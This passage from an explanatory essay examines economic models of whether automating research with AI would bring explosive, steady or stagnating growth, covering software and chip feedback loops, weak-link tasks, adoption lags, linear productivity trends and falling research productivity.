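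Solomonoff predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over those 11 years, not an infinite community, and pointed out that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down. The assumption he considered critical was that the cost of computing would keep falling. That fall had so far depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that for those not yet discovered he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

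His second equation has no term for ideas getting harder to find, so it also sets β to 0. This is more defensible for hardware than it may seem, since Jones's estimate of β for transistor density is only 0.2. In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff argued that AI might have increasing returns to research effort. He reasoned that two scientists working more or less independently produce about twice as much as one, but the parts of a single large machine can share everything they know. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to do far more than n times as much science. In the idea production function, this means a λ above 1 for machines, whereas economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1 for people.

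### The threshold for software

Later versions of the argument put diminishing returns back in, and they often begin with software alone, because better software needs no new factories. Suppose, as in Ord's extreme case, that AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C. If A is the research work that their software gets out of each unit of computing power, the effective number of researchers is L = CA, and the idea production function becomes:

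dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth law with p = 1 + λ − β, so growth is singular if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually state this condition in terms of r = λ/β, the returns to software research, and p exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

The parameter r is useful because researchers can estimate it from the record of human research, before any automation and without measuring λ and β separately. In Jones's model, the long-run growth rate of technology is r times the growth rate of research effort. For example, if the total research effort put into some kind of software has doubled three times while its efficiency has doubled six times, r is about 2. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies this method to several kinds of software. Some of its estimates are above 1 and others are below.

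The threshold assumes that computing power stays fixed, which is conservative because companies would presumably keep buying chips. But writing research labour as CA implies that research requires only thinking. Epoch AI points out that software progress probably also depends on experiments. If better software does not greatly reduce the computing power those experiments need, the equation exaggerates the case for an explosion.

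In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this framework to study a software intelligence explosion, which software improvements can sustain without better hardware. They asked what r would be once AI systems could do all AI research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports that they settled on a range of 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limited computing power for experiments. With λ at 1, the low end of this range corresponds to the last row of the table above, where each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the high end corresponds to the second row, where software becomes infinitely efficient in under seven years.

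The range also depends on what counts as a doubling of software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill count any improvement that helps research as much as doubling efficiency would, where doubling efficiency means getting the same performance from half the computing power. This definition includes improvements that let AI systems do new things, so it gives a considerably higher r than estimates based on efficiency alone. It seems right for this question, because the feedback loop depends on useful research rather than on efficiency itself. But it also makes r harder to measure, since someone has to judge how many efficient copies of an old system would help research as much as a more capable one.

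### Chips and factories

AI could improve chips and their production as well as software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, synthetic data and everything else that does not involve hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories and make more chips. The odds below are rough and do not account for regulation or any other human decision to slow progress.

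| Loop | r | Odds that it can sustain acceleration alone | Odds in combination with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1 | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The figure for chip technology comes from a series of adjustments. Past progress suggests an r of about 5 for all the inputs to chip research together. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume that human thinking supplies 60% of those inputs, which reduces r to 3. They then double it to 6, because better chips can both run more copies of an AI system and train a more capable one. They lower it to about 4 because chip research is getting harder, then lower it again, by an unstated amount, in deference to experts who think the current way of making chips is approaching its physical limits. Most of these steps are guesses, but an estimate of 4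 would have to be four times too high for the true r to be 1.

The claim that chip production will feed on itself needs less evidence. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, r is 1, and any improvement in robot technology raises it above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r, although innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

The value of r for a combination of loops is the sum of their individual values. This is because the amount of research AI can do depends on the product of its software efficiency, the performance of each chip, and the number of chips, and when quantities multiply, their percentage changes add. Suppose 1% more research effort eventually makes software 0.6% better and chips 0.6% better. Neither loop could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, because each 1% increase in effort would lead to a 1.2% increase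 in the amount of research AI can do.

The three loops could also all fail for the same reason. If extra intelligence does not help research much, because something other than thinking limits it, r is lower in all of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill conclude that this correlation makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more plausible. It is also a reason to be cautious about the 90%, which does not come from three independent chances of success. The loops also differ in speed. A software improvement can be used on every existing chip almost at once, whereas a better chip design has to be manufactured first.

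### The explosion condition

The loops described so far assume that AI does all of the research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when it does only part of it. They extend a growth model like Jones's to an economy with several research sectors, each of which can make research in the others more productive. They find that growth becomes explosive if two kinds of feedback, one technological and one economic, are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

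A simplified version, which ignores duplicated research effort, reads:

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + economic feedback > 1

The feedback loop is easiest to understand by following a 1% rise in effective computing power (software efficiency times hardware performance) once around it.

- f_S is the share of software research that AI does. With 1% more effective computing power, the total effort going into software research rises by about f_S per cent. Dividing by β_S, the rate at which software ideas get harder to find, gives the eventual percentage improvement in software.
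- f_H/β_H is the same calculation for hardware research.
- The economic feedback comes from the rest of the economy. More computing power raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research. Solomonoff's R played a similar part, except that he kept the budget fixed.
- The 1 on the right is the original 1%. If more than that comes back, each trip around the loop adds more than the last.

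Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the wider economy. If AI does all software research and nothing else, the left-hand side is 1/1 = 1, exactly at the threshold. If AI does only hardware research, each percentage point of automation counts five times as much (1/0.2 = 5), so a share of 20% reaches the threshold. If AI does the same share f of both, the two terms add up to 6f, which reaches 1 when f is about 17%.

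Automating the same share of work everywhere lowers the threshold to 13%. Research on general technology contributes little to this, because ideas in the wider economy get harder to find so quickly. Even if its term of 1/3.1 counted in full alongside the other two, the threshold would fall only from 17% to 16%, so most of the remaining reduction comes from the economic feedback.

These thresholds are very low, but they depend heavily on the β of 0.2 for hardware. If that β were 0.4, AI would have to do 40% of hardware research on its own, or 29% of both hardware and software research. The value of 0.2 describes a long period in which engineers kept finding ways to shrink transistors. It would be too low for the future if they are running out of ways to do so, as some of the experts whose work Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consulted believe.

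Jones's doubt about his own model of partial automation also applies here. Computers have done some of the work of designing chips for decades without causing an explosion. Their share may have stayed below the threshold of a fifth, or the model may leave out something important. The economy may also have already crossed the threshold, but only just, in which case growth would look exponential for a very long time, as it does with a growth exponent of 1.1.

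Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. So little automation outside software is enough because, in the simplified condition, software contributes 1 and hardware contributes 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The total of 1.25 is well over the threshold even before any economic feedback.

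The six-year figure depends on the simulation's assumptions. The simulation takes the automation as given, so it does not predict when AI will be able to do all software research. It also assumes that software ideas get harder to find no faster than a β of 1 implies. With a β of 2, the software and hardware terms would add up to 0.75, and at 5% automation the economic feedback would probably be too weak to make up the difference.

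### A race against scarce tasks

The simplified condition treats f as a fixed weight, so that 1% more computing power always adds f per cent to research effort. This holds only if the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which measures how easily one can replace another, is 1. Many economists expect it to be lower for tasks within a single project. If it is, the tasks that people do increasingly limit progress as computing power grows, and extra computing power adds less and less. For example, a team that can analyse a million experiments a day gains little if people still have to set up each one by hand. A loop that started above the threshold would then fall below it.

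A standard formula for combining tasks gives the size of this limit. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks, the human researchers concentrate on the rest, and their number stays the same. However much computing power AI has, research can be at most 1/(1−f)^(1/(1−σ)) times as fast as it was without AI, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below 1. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the maximum is 10 times when no task can replace any other (σ = 0) and 100 times when σ is 0.5.

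But the limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. At 99% automation, the two maximums rise to 100 and 10,000. Growing computing power makes the remaining human tasks a tighter constraint, but further automation leaves fewer of them. This is why Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

"Fast enough" is a demanding requirement. Suppose people's share of the tasks halves every year. With σ at 0, the maximum speed of research then doubles every year, which is very fast but still exponential. For growth to keep accelerating, people's share has to shrink at an increasing rate, or AI has to take over the last task by some definite date. If even 1% of the tasks stay with people permanently and nothing can substitute for them, acceleration eventually ends. The first objection that Aghion and colleagues list, that an essential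 task might never be automated, therefore still holds. But the result does show that the existence of bottlenecks today is not enough to rule out an explosion. Someone who expects bottlenecks to prevent one also has to explain why automation would stall before it reaches them.

### Dates and ceilings

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish five questions about the handover of research from people to AI: whether progress accelerates, how suddenly the handover happens, how much faster progress becomes immediately afterwards, how fast progress could eventually get, and how far it could go before reaching physical limits. The explosion condition does not answer the last four.

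The condition gives no date because it doesn't measure speed. Suppose r is 1.2 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after about nine years. If λ is 0.5, each takes 94% as long, and efficiency becomes infinite after about 18 years. If the first doubling takes ten years instead of one, these times become about 92 and 178 years. All four cases meet the condition by the same margin, since r is 1.2 in each. The equations also ignore generation time, the time one full round of the self-improvement loop takes, which could delay all four dates further.

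The condition also gives no ceiling, since an equation with p above 1 has no built-in limit, so anyone who wants one has to assume it separately. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the research organisation Forethought assumes that after AI takes over the research, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits. Forethought equates this with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, because the effective computing power used to train AI has been growing about tenfold a year.

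The ceiling on software efficiency affects the outcome much more than it affects the timing. In the example with λ at 1 and a first doubling of one year, software becomes a million times more efficient after a little over eight years and ten quadrillion times more efficient less than a year later. A forecaster could therefore misjudge the ceiling by a factor of ten billion and still be less than a year off about when AI would reach it.

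Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill accept that such limits exist. As a technology approaches them, r falls below 1 and acceleration stops, so in their view every period of accelerating growth is part of an S-curve. Unlike people who expect progress to level off soon, they think the steep part of the curve may still lie ahead, and that AI research could progress through it without much human help.

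## The case for steady growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years. Americans adopted electricity, cars and computers in that time, and none of these permanently raised the growth rate. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks readers to imagine learning in 1970 how cheap computing would become. Growth stayed at about 2%, though someone with that knowledge would naturally have expected an unrecognisable economy.

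Economists who expect AI to leave growth near its usual rate rely on this record and on several explanations for it. The explanations matter more, because they indicate what would have to be different about AI for growth to change.

### A constant rate from ever more researchers

In the leading growth models of the early 1990s, the percentage growth rate of technology rose with the number of researchers, so a country that doubled its research workforce should have grown much faster. Charles Jones observed in 1995 that research effort had increased greatly while growth had not. His solution was the β in the idea production function, which implies that constant growth requires a growing number of researchers.

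Trammell and Korinek show that automating research could have only a small lasting effect on growth, even if a lack of researchers is what limits it. With Jones's estimate of β for the whole economy, about 3, λ at 1 and a population growing by 1% a year, technology grows by a third of a per cent a year in the long run. If machines do all the research but people remain essential for producing goods, the stock of research machines grows with the economy. Research effort then grows faster than population, and the long-run growth rate becomes λn/(β − λ), or half a per cent a year. Growth would temporarily be faster than this while companies moved capital into research.

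This result depends on the high β for the economy as a whole. With the β of 0.2 for chips, growth would explode.

Other accounts of constant growth leave even less room for AI to raise growth. Some research may consist of experiments that must be done in sequence, so that beyond some point extra researchers add nothing. Commercial incentives may instead limit growth, because a company profits from an invention only until a rival improves on it. If inventions came faster, each would be profitable for less time, and companies would invest less in them. In one of Aghion, Jones and Jones's models, automating part of research lowers growth for this reason. Trammell and Korinek note that these accounts are hard to distinguish from Jones's using the data, and that machines might be better than people at working in parallel, which would raise the limit set by experiments.

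### Weak links

Two tasks are complements if doing more of one cannot make up for doing too little of the other. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. Better engines would not have saved it. Economists call such tasks weak links, because the slowest or worst of them limits the overall result.

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, and AI can speed up 90 of those hours but not the other 10. If AI makes that part of the work ten times faster, the 90 hours shrink to 9, so the product takes 19 hours and the same workers produce 5.3 times as much. If AI makes it instantaneous, the product still takes 10 hours, so output can reach at most 10 times its original level, which is less than double what the tenfold speedup achieves.

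The example assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3, which is about the average estimate from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, although some recent estimates are between 0.4 and 0.7. The paper treats these estimates as upper limits for σ because companies also hand whole tasks over to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

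They also look at the share of income that goes to computers. If computers could easily replace other inputs, this share should have risen as computers became cheaper. It fell instead, from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0% recently. This is good evidence that weak links limited the gains from past computers. It is less informative about AI, which may be able to take over tasks that earlier computers could not do at any price.

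Jones and Tonetti then ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output would be multiplied by 1/(1−s) raised to the power σ/(1−σ).

| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Gain if machines do all software tasks (2% of output) | Gain if machines do all cognitive tasks (a third of output) |
|---|---|---|
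| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At their preferred σ of 0.3, infinitely productive machines for all cognitive work would raise output by a little under 20%. The gain is surprisingly small partly because the formula holds everything else fixed, so the people who used to do cognitive work in effect sit idle. These people earn about half of all wages. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same assumptions would give a gain of 48%. Once investment had also raised the capital stock in line with output, output would be 2.7 times its original level. Weak links still keep the gain finite, but the 20% figure is better read as the effect before workers and capital adjust.

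### Steady automation, steady growth

If weak links hold output back so firmly, past growth is harder to explain. Aghion, Jones and Jones answer that machines kept taking over more of the weak links. They show that growth is exponential if machines take over a constant share of the *remaining* tasks each year.

Each time the number of remaining tasks halves, the same workers can put twice as much labour into each one. If there is plenty of capital for the automated tasks, output per person grows at x/(1−σ), where x is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. This rate doesn't depend on how many tasks have already been automated. With σ at 0.3, an x of 1.4% gives growth of 2% a year.

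Automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate, as Clancy shows with an example in *What if we could automate invention?* If each step forward in technology takes twice as much work as the last, and the number of inventors grows by 0.7% a year, a step takes a century. If machines also take on 2.3% of the remaining research tasks each year, the labour available for each remaining task grows by 3% a year, and a step takes about 23 years. After a century, people do only a tenth of the original tasks, but a step still takes about 23 years.

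This would explain why growth didn't speed up even as computers did more and more of the work of research, a fact that made Jones doubt his own model of partial automation. It also implies that automation should have proceeded at a fairly constant rate, which economists can check.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure that rate. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list a hundred or more essential tasks for each of several American industries and for private business as a whole, then judge which of them machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average they took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, slightly less since 2000. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives growth of 2.4% a year. Jones and Tonetti's own measure of how fast labour became more productive is 2.3%.

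Jones and Tonetti also find that automating a task adds nothing to growth at first, because a company switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and people mostly don't. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had improved as they did, the economy would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain.

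The close match between 2.4% and 2.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because σ and the automation rate are both uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement". With σ at 0.1, the lost growth is 57% instead of 87%. If the true automation rate is half of what ChatGPT reported, machines' estimated advantage over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and little of the finding holds. Automation does seem to have been long and gradual, but these estimates can't show that its pace was constant enough to explain constant growth.

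### What weak links imply for AI

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with automation and new ideas speeding each other up. Growth accelerates for at least the next 50 years in every case they consider, so their results support permanently steady growth less than their emphasis on weak links might suggest.

In one version, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth begins at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

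Even in the slow version, growth eventually rises well above 2% a year. Jones and Tonetti use a number, Φ, for the strength of the feedback between technology and output. If Φ is below 1 and machines gradually take over all but a vanishing share of tasks, long-run growth is Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. Their Φ for private business is 0.95, which gives long-run growth of 19% a year if n is 1%, though the economy takes far more than a century to approach that rate. A Φ of 0.9 would give 9%, and a Φ of 1 or more would give explosive growth. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to distinguish between these outcomes.

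For the next few decades, though, the slow version is close to steady growth, and the main disagreement is over how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Jones and Tonetti's method cannot rule this out, because it bases the speed of automation on the past record of either the economy or the computer industry, and AI could be faster than both.

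### Slow adoption

A machine that can do a task does not affect output until people use it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes this point central and distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting organisations to adopt those products. They argue that adoption moves only as fast as people, companies and institutions can change, so AI's economic effects will take decades. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they also rearranged the factory around it.

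Slow adoption can make a very large gain look ordinary. A technology that doubles output adds about 15 percentage points to annual growth if the doubling takes five years, but only about 1.7 if it takes 40.

But a delay in adoption does not by itself keep growth steady. If every improvement reached the economy ten years late, output would follow the same path ten years later, including any acceleration. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds delays of a few years between investment and its results to a model of explosive growth, and the growth rate falls only slightly. To keep growth steady, adoption would have to get slower as AI improved, or some organisations would have to refuse AI permanently. Slow adoption also does little to slow AI research, because an AI company can use its own new model immediately.

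In the best-known low forecast of AI's effects, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Both estimates were judgements about what AI could profitably do at the time and soon after, so they are of limited use for today's systems.

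Productivity figures for 2025 and 2026 are not enough to show which estimate was closer. According to *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022), American TFP growth has typically varied by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year since the Second World War, so a two-year average could easily be a point too high or too low by chance. Even a ten-year average could be off by about half a point, which is nearly as large as the gap between the two estimates, though the error would be somewhat smaller if the calmer years since 1980 are a better guide. But a few years of data should be enough to detect or rule out an acceleration like the one in Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry scenario.

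### Steady amounts instead of steady percentages

The economist Thomas Philippon thinks economists have misdescribed past TFP growth. He finds that TFP grows by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, which corresponds to p = 0 in the growth law. If American TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. That was 2.45% growth at first, but by 2019 TFP was about 2.8, so the same increase was only 0.9%. On this view, the productivity slowdown needs no special explanation.

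Income per person still curves upwards, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. With the usual assumptions about capital, income follows the growth law with a p of about 0.3. Yearly gains in income keep getting larger, but the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Philippon calculates that, with population constant, output would double between 2020 and 2060 if TFP grew exponentially at its recent average rate, and would rise by 59% if TFP grew linearly.

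A straight line and a gentle exponential look alike over short periods, so Philippon tests each on data that was not used to fit it. He fits both to American total factor productivity from 1947 to 1983 and extends them to 2019. The line predicts the later figures well, while the exponential is much too high. He repeats the exercise with rolling ten-year forecasts for 23 countries, and the exponential's errors are typically 30% to 60% larger than the line's.

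Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, make the test harder for the linear model by initially giving the exponential model a 90% probability, then revising it as each year's forecasts succeed or fail. Apart from a short dip in the 2000s, the probability of the linear model has been close to 100% since about 1980. Its typical ten-year forecast error is smaller than the exponential model's in 22 of the 23 countries. Professional economists' forecasts also fit the linear model better, even though the textbooks they learned from assume exponential growth.

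A comment in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth* draws on a critique from the forum LessWrong, which holds that the linear model performs better mainly because of how it treats random errors. The critique is partly right. Before the Second World War, TFP growth varied by almost 5 percentage points a year, over three times as much as afterwards, while the variation in absolute amounts barely changed. A model whose errors have a constant absolute size can therefore score better even if its trend is wrong. But Callum Jones and colleagues also compare the central forecasts without the predicted spread around them, and for the United States the linear model's average squared error is still less than half the exponential model's. The objection therefore weakens the case for linear growth without removing it, at least for forecasts of about ten years.

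A single straight line clearly fails over centuries. Philippon needs a new, steeper line starting between 1650 and 1700, another starting in about 1830, and another in about 1930. He connects these breaks with general-purpose technologies, inventions such as electricity that change production in many industries. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* accepts the result for recent decades but objects that nothing in the model explains when the breaks come or how large they are. Philippon suggests that the probability of a break in any given year is roughly 0.5% to 1%. If so, breaks should not become more frequent over time, but the long acceleration before 1900 suggests that they became either more frequent or larger. Forecasters therefore can't use the model to predict whether AI will cause the next break.

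Philippon argues on theoretical grounds that discoveries add to knowledge without multiplying it. He asks what would have happened if America's productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. Under exponential growth, output per hour today would be twice as high, because every later discovery would have built on a higher base. Under linear growth, GDP would be about 15% higher. He reasonably finds the first answer wildly implausible.

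Even if TFP has grown linearly so far, it could grow faster with AI. In Philippon's equation, the yearly gain in TFP depends on the amount of research. If AI did all the research, and the number of AI researchers rose in proportion to the level of technology, growth could become exponential. Philippon writes that exponential growth in services seems nearly impossible "short of a true AI revolution".

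### When machines reach the remaining tasks

Weak-link tasks limit growth only while people still have to do them. Trammell and Korinek reject the idea that new kinds of work will always create more such tasks. People have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, and a machine that matched them all could do any new job as well as the old ones. If such machines were affordable, the supply of workers would no longer limit how fast capital could produce more capital. Output could then grow quickly even if technology did not improve, and ever faster if it did.

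Steady growth also tends to undermine itself, because rising wages make expensive machines worth buying. If wages grew by 2% a year, a robot that can do everything a worker does but costs ten times as much would become competitive in a little over a century, even if its price never fell. Faster progress in AI would bring that date forward.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if hardware able to do an average American worker's job costs $15,000 and the economy reinvests a fifth of its output, the economy will grow by more than 30% a year, even with no further technological progress. They derive the $15,000 figure from the price of computing and a rough estimate of the brain's processing power. They discuss nine objections, including regulation, scarce energy and customers who prefer people, and find none of them decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth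 this century at about even.

Even if limited natural resources eventually stopped growth from accelerating, the steady rate could be much higher than today's. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines do all the work and owners of natural resources receive 5% of income. If technology improved by 1% a year, output per person would grow by about 1.5% a year in today's economy, while total output would grow by about 20% a year in the automated one.

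The remaining defence of steady growth is that some tasks will always need a person. Jones and Tonetti's examples include calming a confused dementia patient during the night and running a kindergarten class. Customers may also insist on people in sport, religion or childcare. If such tasks are essential and nothing can replace them, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes. In the simulations based on private business, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so several more decades of growth near 2% would not show which one lay ahead.

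## The case for stagnation

In Jones's model, steady growth requires research effort to keep rising. People who expect stagnation accept much of this model but doubt that the effort can keep rising, and the recent record gives them some support. The United States granted about 99,000 patents in 1990 and 208,000 in 2010, with most of the increase coming from computing and electronics. Yet *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2024) points out that American productivity has grown very little since the mid-2000s, and that many other rich countries have done worse. Slow growth alongside so much invention is what we would expect if bottlenecks were already growing faster than innovations.

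### What a researcher achieves

The main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which measures how much progress a given amount of research produces. It divides a technology's yearly percentage growth by the research effort behind it and calls the result research productivity. It usually measures effort as research spending divided by the earnings of college graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate, research productivity would stay constant.

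It fell in nearly every case they examined.

| Field | Measure of progress | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Growth of TFP | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |
| Computer chips | Growth of transistor density | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn seed | Growth of yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Wheat seed | Growth of yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
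| New drugs | Number approved | 1970–2007 | 9 | 11 |
| Breast cancer | Years of life saved | 1975–2006 | 16 | 23 |
| Heart disease | Years of life saved | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |

Chips are the best-known case. Under Moore's law, transistor density doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35% a year. Chipmakers kept up this pace for over four decades, but by the end it took 18 times as many researchers as at the start. The increase ranges from 8 to 26 times depending on how one counts the industry's research spending.

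Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015 while seed research expanded much faster, so research productivity fell. The declines are smaller if research on pesticides and herbicides counts too, and for cotton, productivity then rises slightly.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues count absolute gains because life expectancy has risen by a steady number of years per decade. They measure research effort on cancer and heart disease by the number of published clinical trials. Each cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. Research productivity for cancer had risen until the mid-1980s, however, so a field can become easier before it becomes harder. Research productivity for new drugs also recovered somewhat, and by 2014 it had fallen only fivefold since 1970.

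Research productivity in the economy as a whole has halved about every 13 years. Bloom and colleagues published a revised version of the study in 2020 that reached the same general conclusion.

If growth is constant and research effort rises 18-fold, research productivity falls 18-fold by definition, even if researchers have as many good ideas as ever. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But measuring progress in absolute amounts, as Philippon does, would not remove the decline. If TFP gained the same amount each year while effort rose 23-fold, the gain per researcher fell 23-fold.

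Bloom and colleagues also mention that established companies may do more "defensive" research to protect their market position. In that case, research productivity would fall even if ideas were no harder to find.

### Doubling the effort every 13 years

If research productivity halves every 13 years, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. Expecting steady growth rather than stagnation therefore means assuming that effort can keep doubling. The data are consistent with both views, because they cover a period in which effort did keep rising.

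Bloom and colleagues estimate β for the whole economy at 3.4. Suppose TFP is growing by 1.5% a year, about its historical average, and research effort stops rising. The idea production function then implies that growth falls to 0.75% after about 20 years and to under 0.4% after 60. Each halving takes longer than the last because slower progress uses up the easier ideas more slowly. After 60 years, technology would be about 1.5 times its starting level, compared with almost 2.5 times if growth had stayed at 1.5%.

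Since the 1930s, research effort already seems to have grown slightly too slowly to offset falling research productivity. Effort grew by 4.3% a year while research productivity fell by about 5%, so TFP growth dropped by a factor of 1.8. Starting in the 1930s exaggerates the drop, because that decade was unusually good for American productivity. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, growth held up, and rising effort accounts for the whole decline in research productivity.

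β also explains why research productivity can fall fastest in the industry that is progressing fastest. In chips it fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. Each doubling of density made the next one only a little harder, but there were a great many doublings. Demand for better chips was strong enough to pay for the additional researchers. Most industries have a higher β and less money to spend on research, so they are more likely to stagnate than chips are.

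### Fewer people, fewer researchers

Research effort can grow faster than population for a while, as a larger share of people go into research, but in the long run it depends on how many people there are. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) notes that women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average, and considers what would happen if the world's population shrank indefinitely. In standard models, living standards then stop rising while the population gradually disappears. According to an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Jones calls this outcome an "Empty Planet" and the alternative, in which population and living standards both keep growing, an "Expanding Cosmos".

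A shrinking population leads to a plateau because it limits how much research people will ever do. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to 100 years' work by today's researchers. If it falls by 0.5% a year, the total is 200 years' work. With β at 3 and technology initially growing by 2% a year, this doubling raises the highest level technology can reach only from 1.9 times today's level to about 2.4 times.

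Higher birth rates could prevent this, but Jones finds that even a society that adopts the best available policy can end up on the Empty Planet path if it waits too long.

Population decline provides the most complete argument for a plateau, but it would also take the longest to have an effect. A population shrinking by 1% a year takes 70 years to halve, and countries that now do little research could add researchers for much of that time. The argument also assumes that people do the research, which was a safer assumption in 2022 than it is now.

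### Uneven progress among suppliers

Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson offer a different explanation, in which ideas need not be getting harder to find in general. An industry can often improve its products only if several of its inputs improve together. For example, makers of electric cars had better software and sensors for years before they had good enough batteries. In 1997 the first Toyota Prius still relied mainly on a petrol engine. Lithium-ion batteries later made mass-produced electric cars possible, along with drones and other products that few people had foreseen.

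Suppose a carmaker has two equally important suppliers. If both improve by 3%, the carmaker can probably do more with those improvements than if one improves by 6% and the other doesn't improve, even though the average is the same. This is the weak-link argument applied to innovation instead of output.

Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson tested whether uneven progress among suppliers slows an industry's productivity growth. They combined productivity figures for 462 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007 with records of what each industry bought from the others, and added 42 industries outside manufacturing from 1987 on. Among industries whose suppliers had improved equally on average, those whose suppliers had improved less evenly had slower productivity growth. The result was similar when they used patents instead of productivity.

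Progress also became more uneven. The variance of productivity growth across manufacturing industries roughly tripled after the mid-1970s, largely because productivity in computers and electronics grew faster than in other industries. The industries holding others back included pharmaceuticals and turbine generators. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that if the variance had stayed at its 1977–87 level, manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast as it did between 1997 and 2007. By this estimate, uneven progress accounts for nearly all of the slowdown in manufacturing productivity growth.

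That share is probably too high as a measure of what went wrong. The calculation lowers the variance without changing suppliers' average progress, but in practice computers raised both. Slower progress in computers would have made suppliers' progress more even but also lowered the average, so the full benefit was possible only if the other industries caught up.

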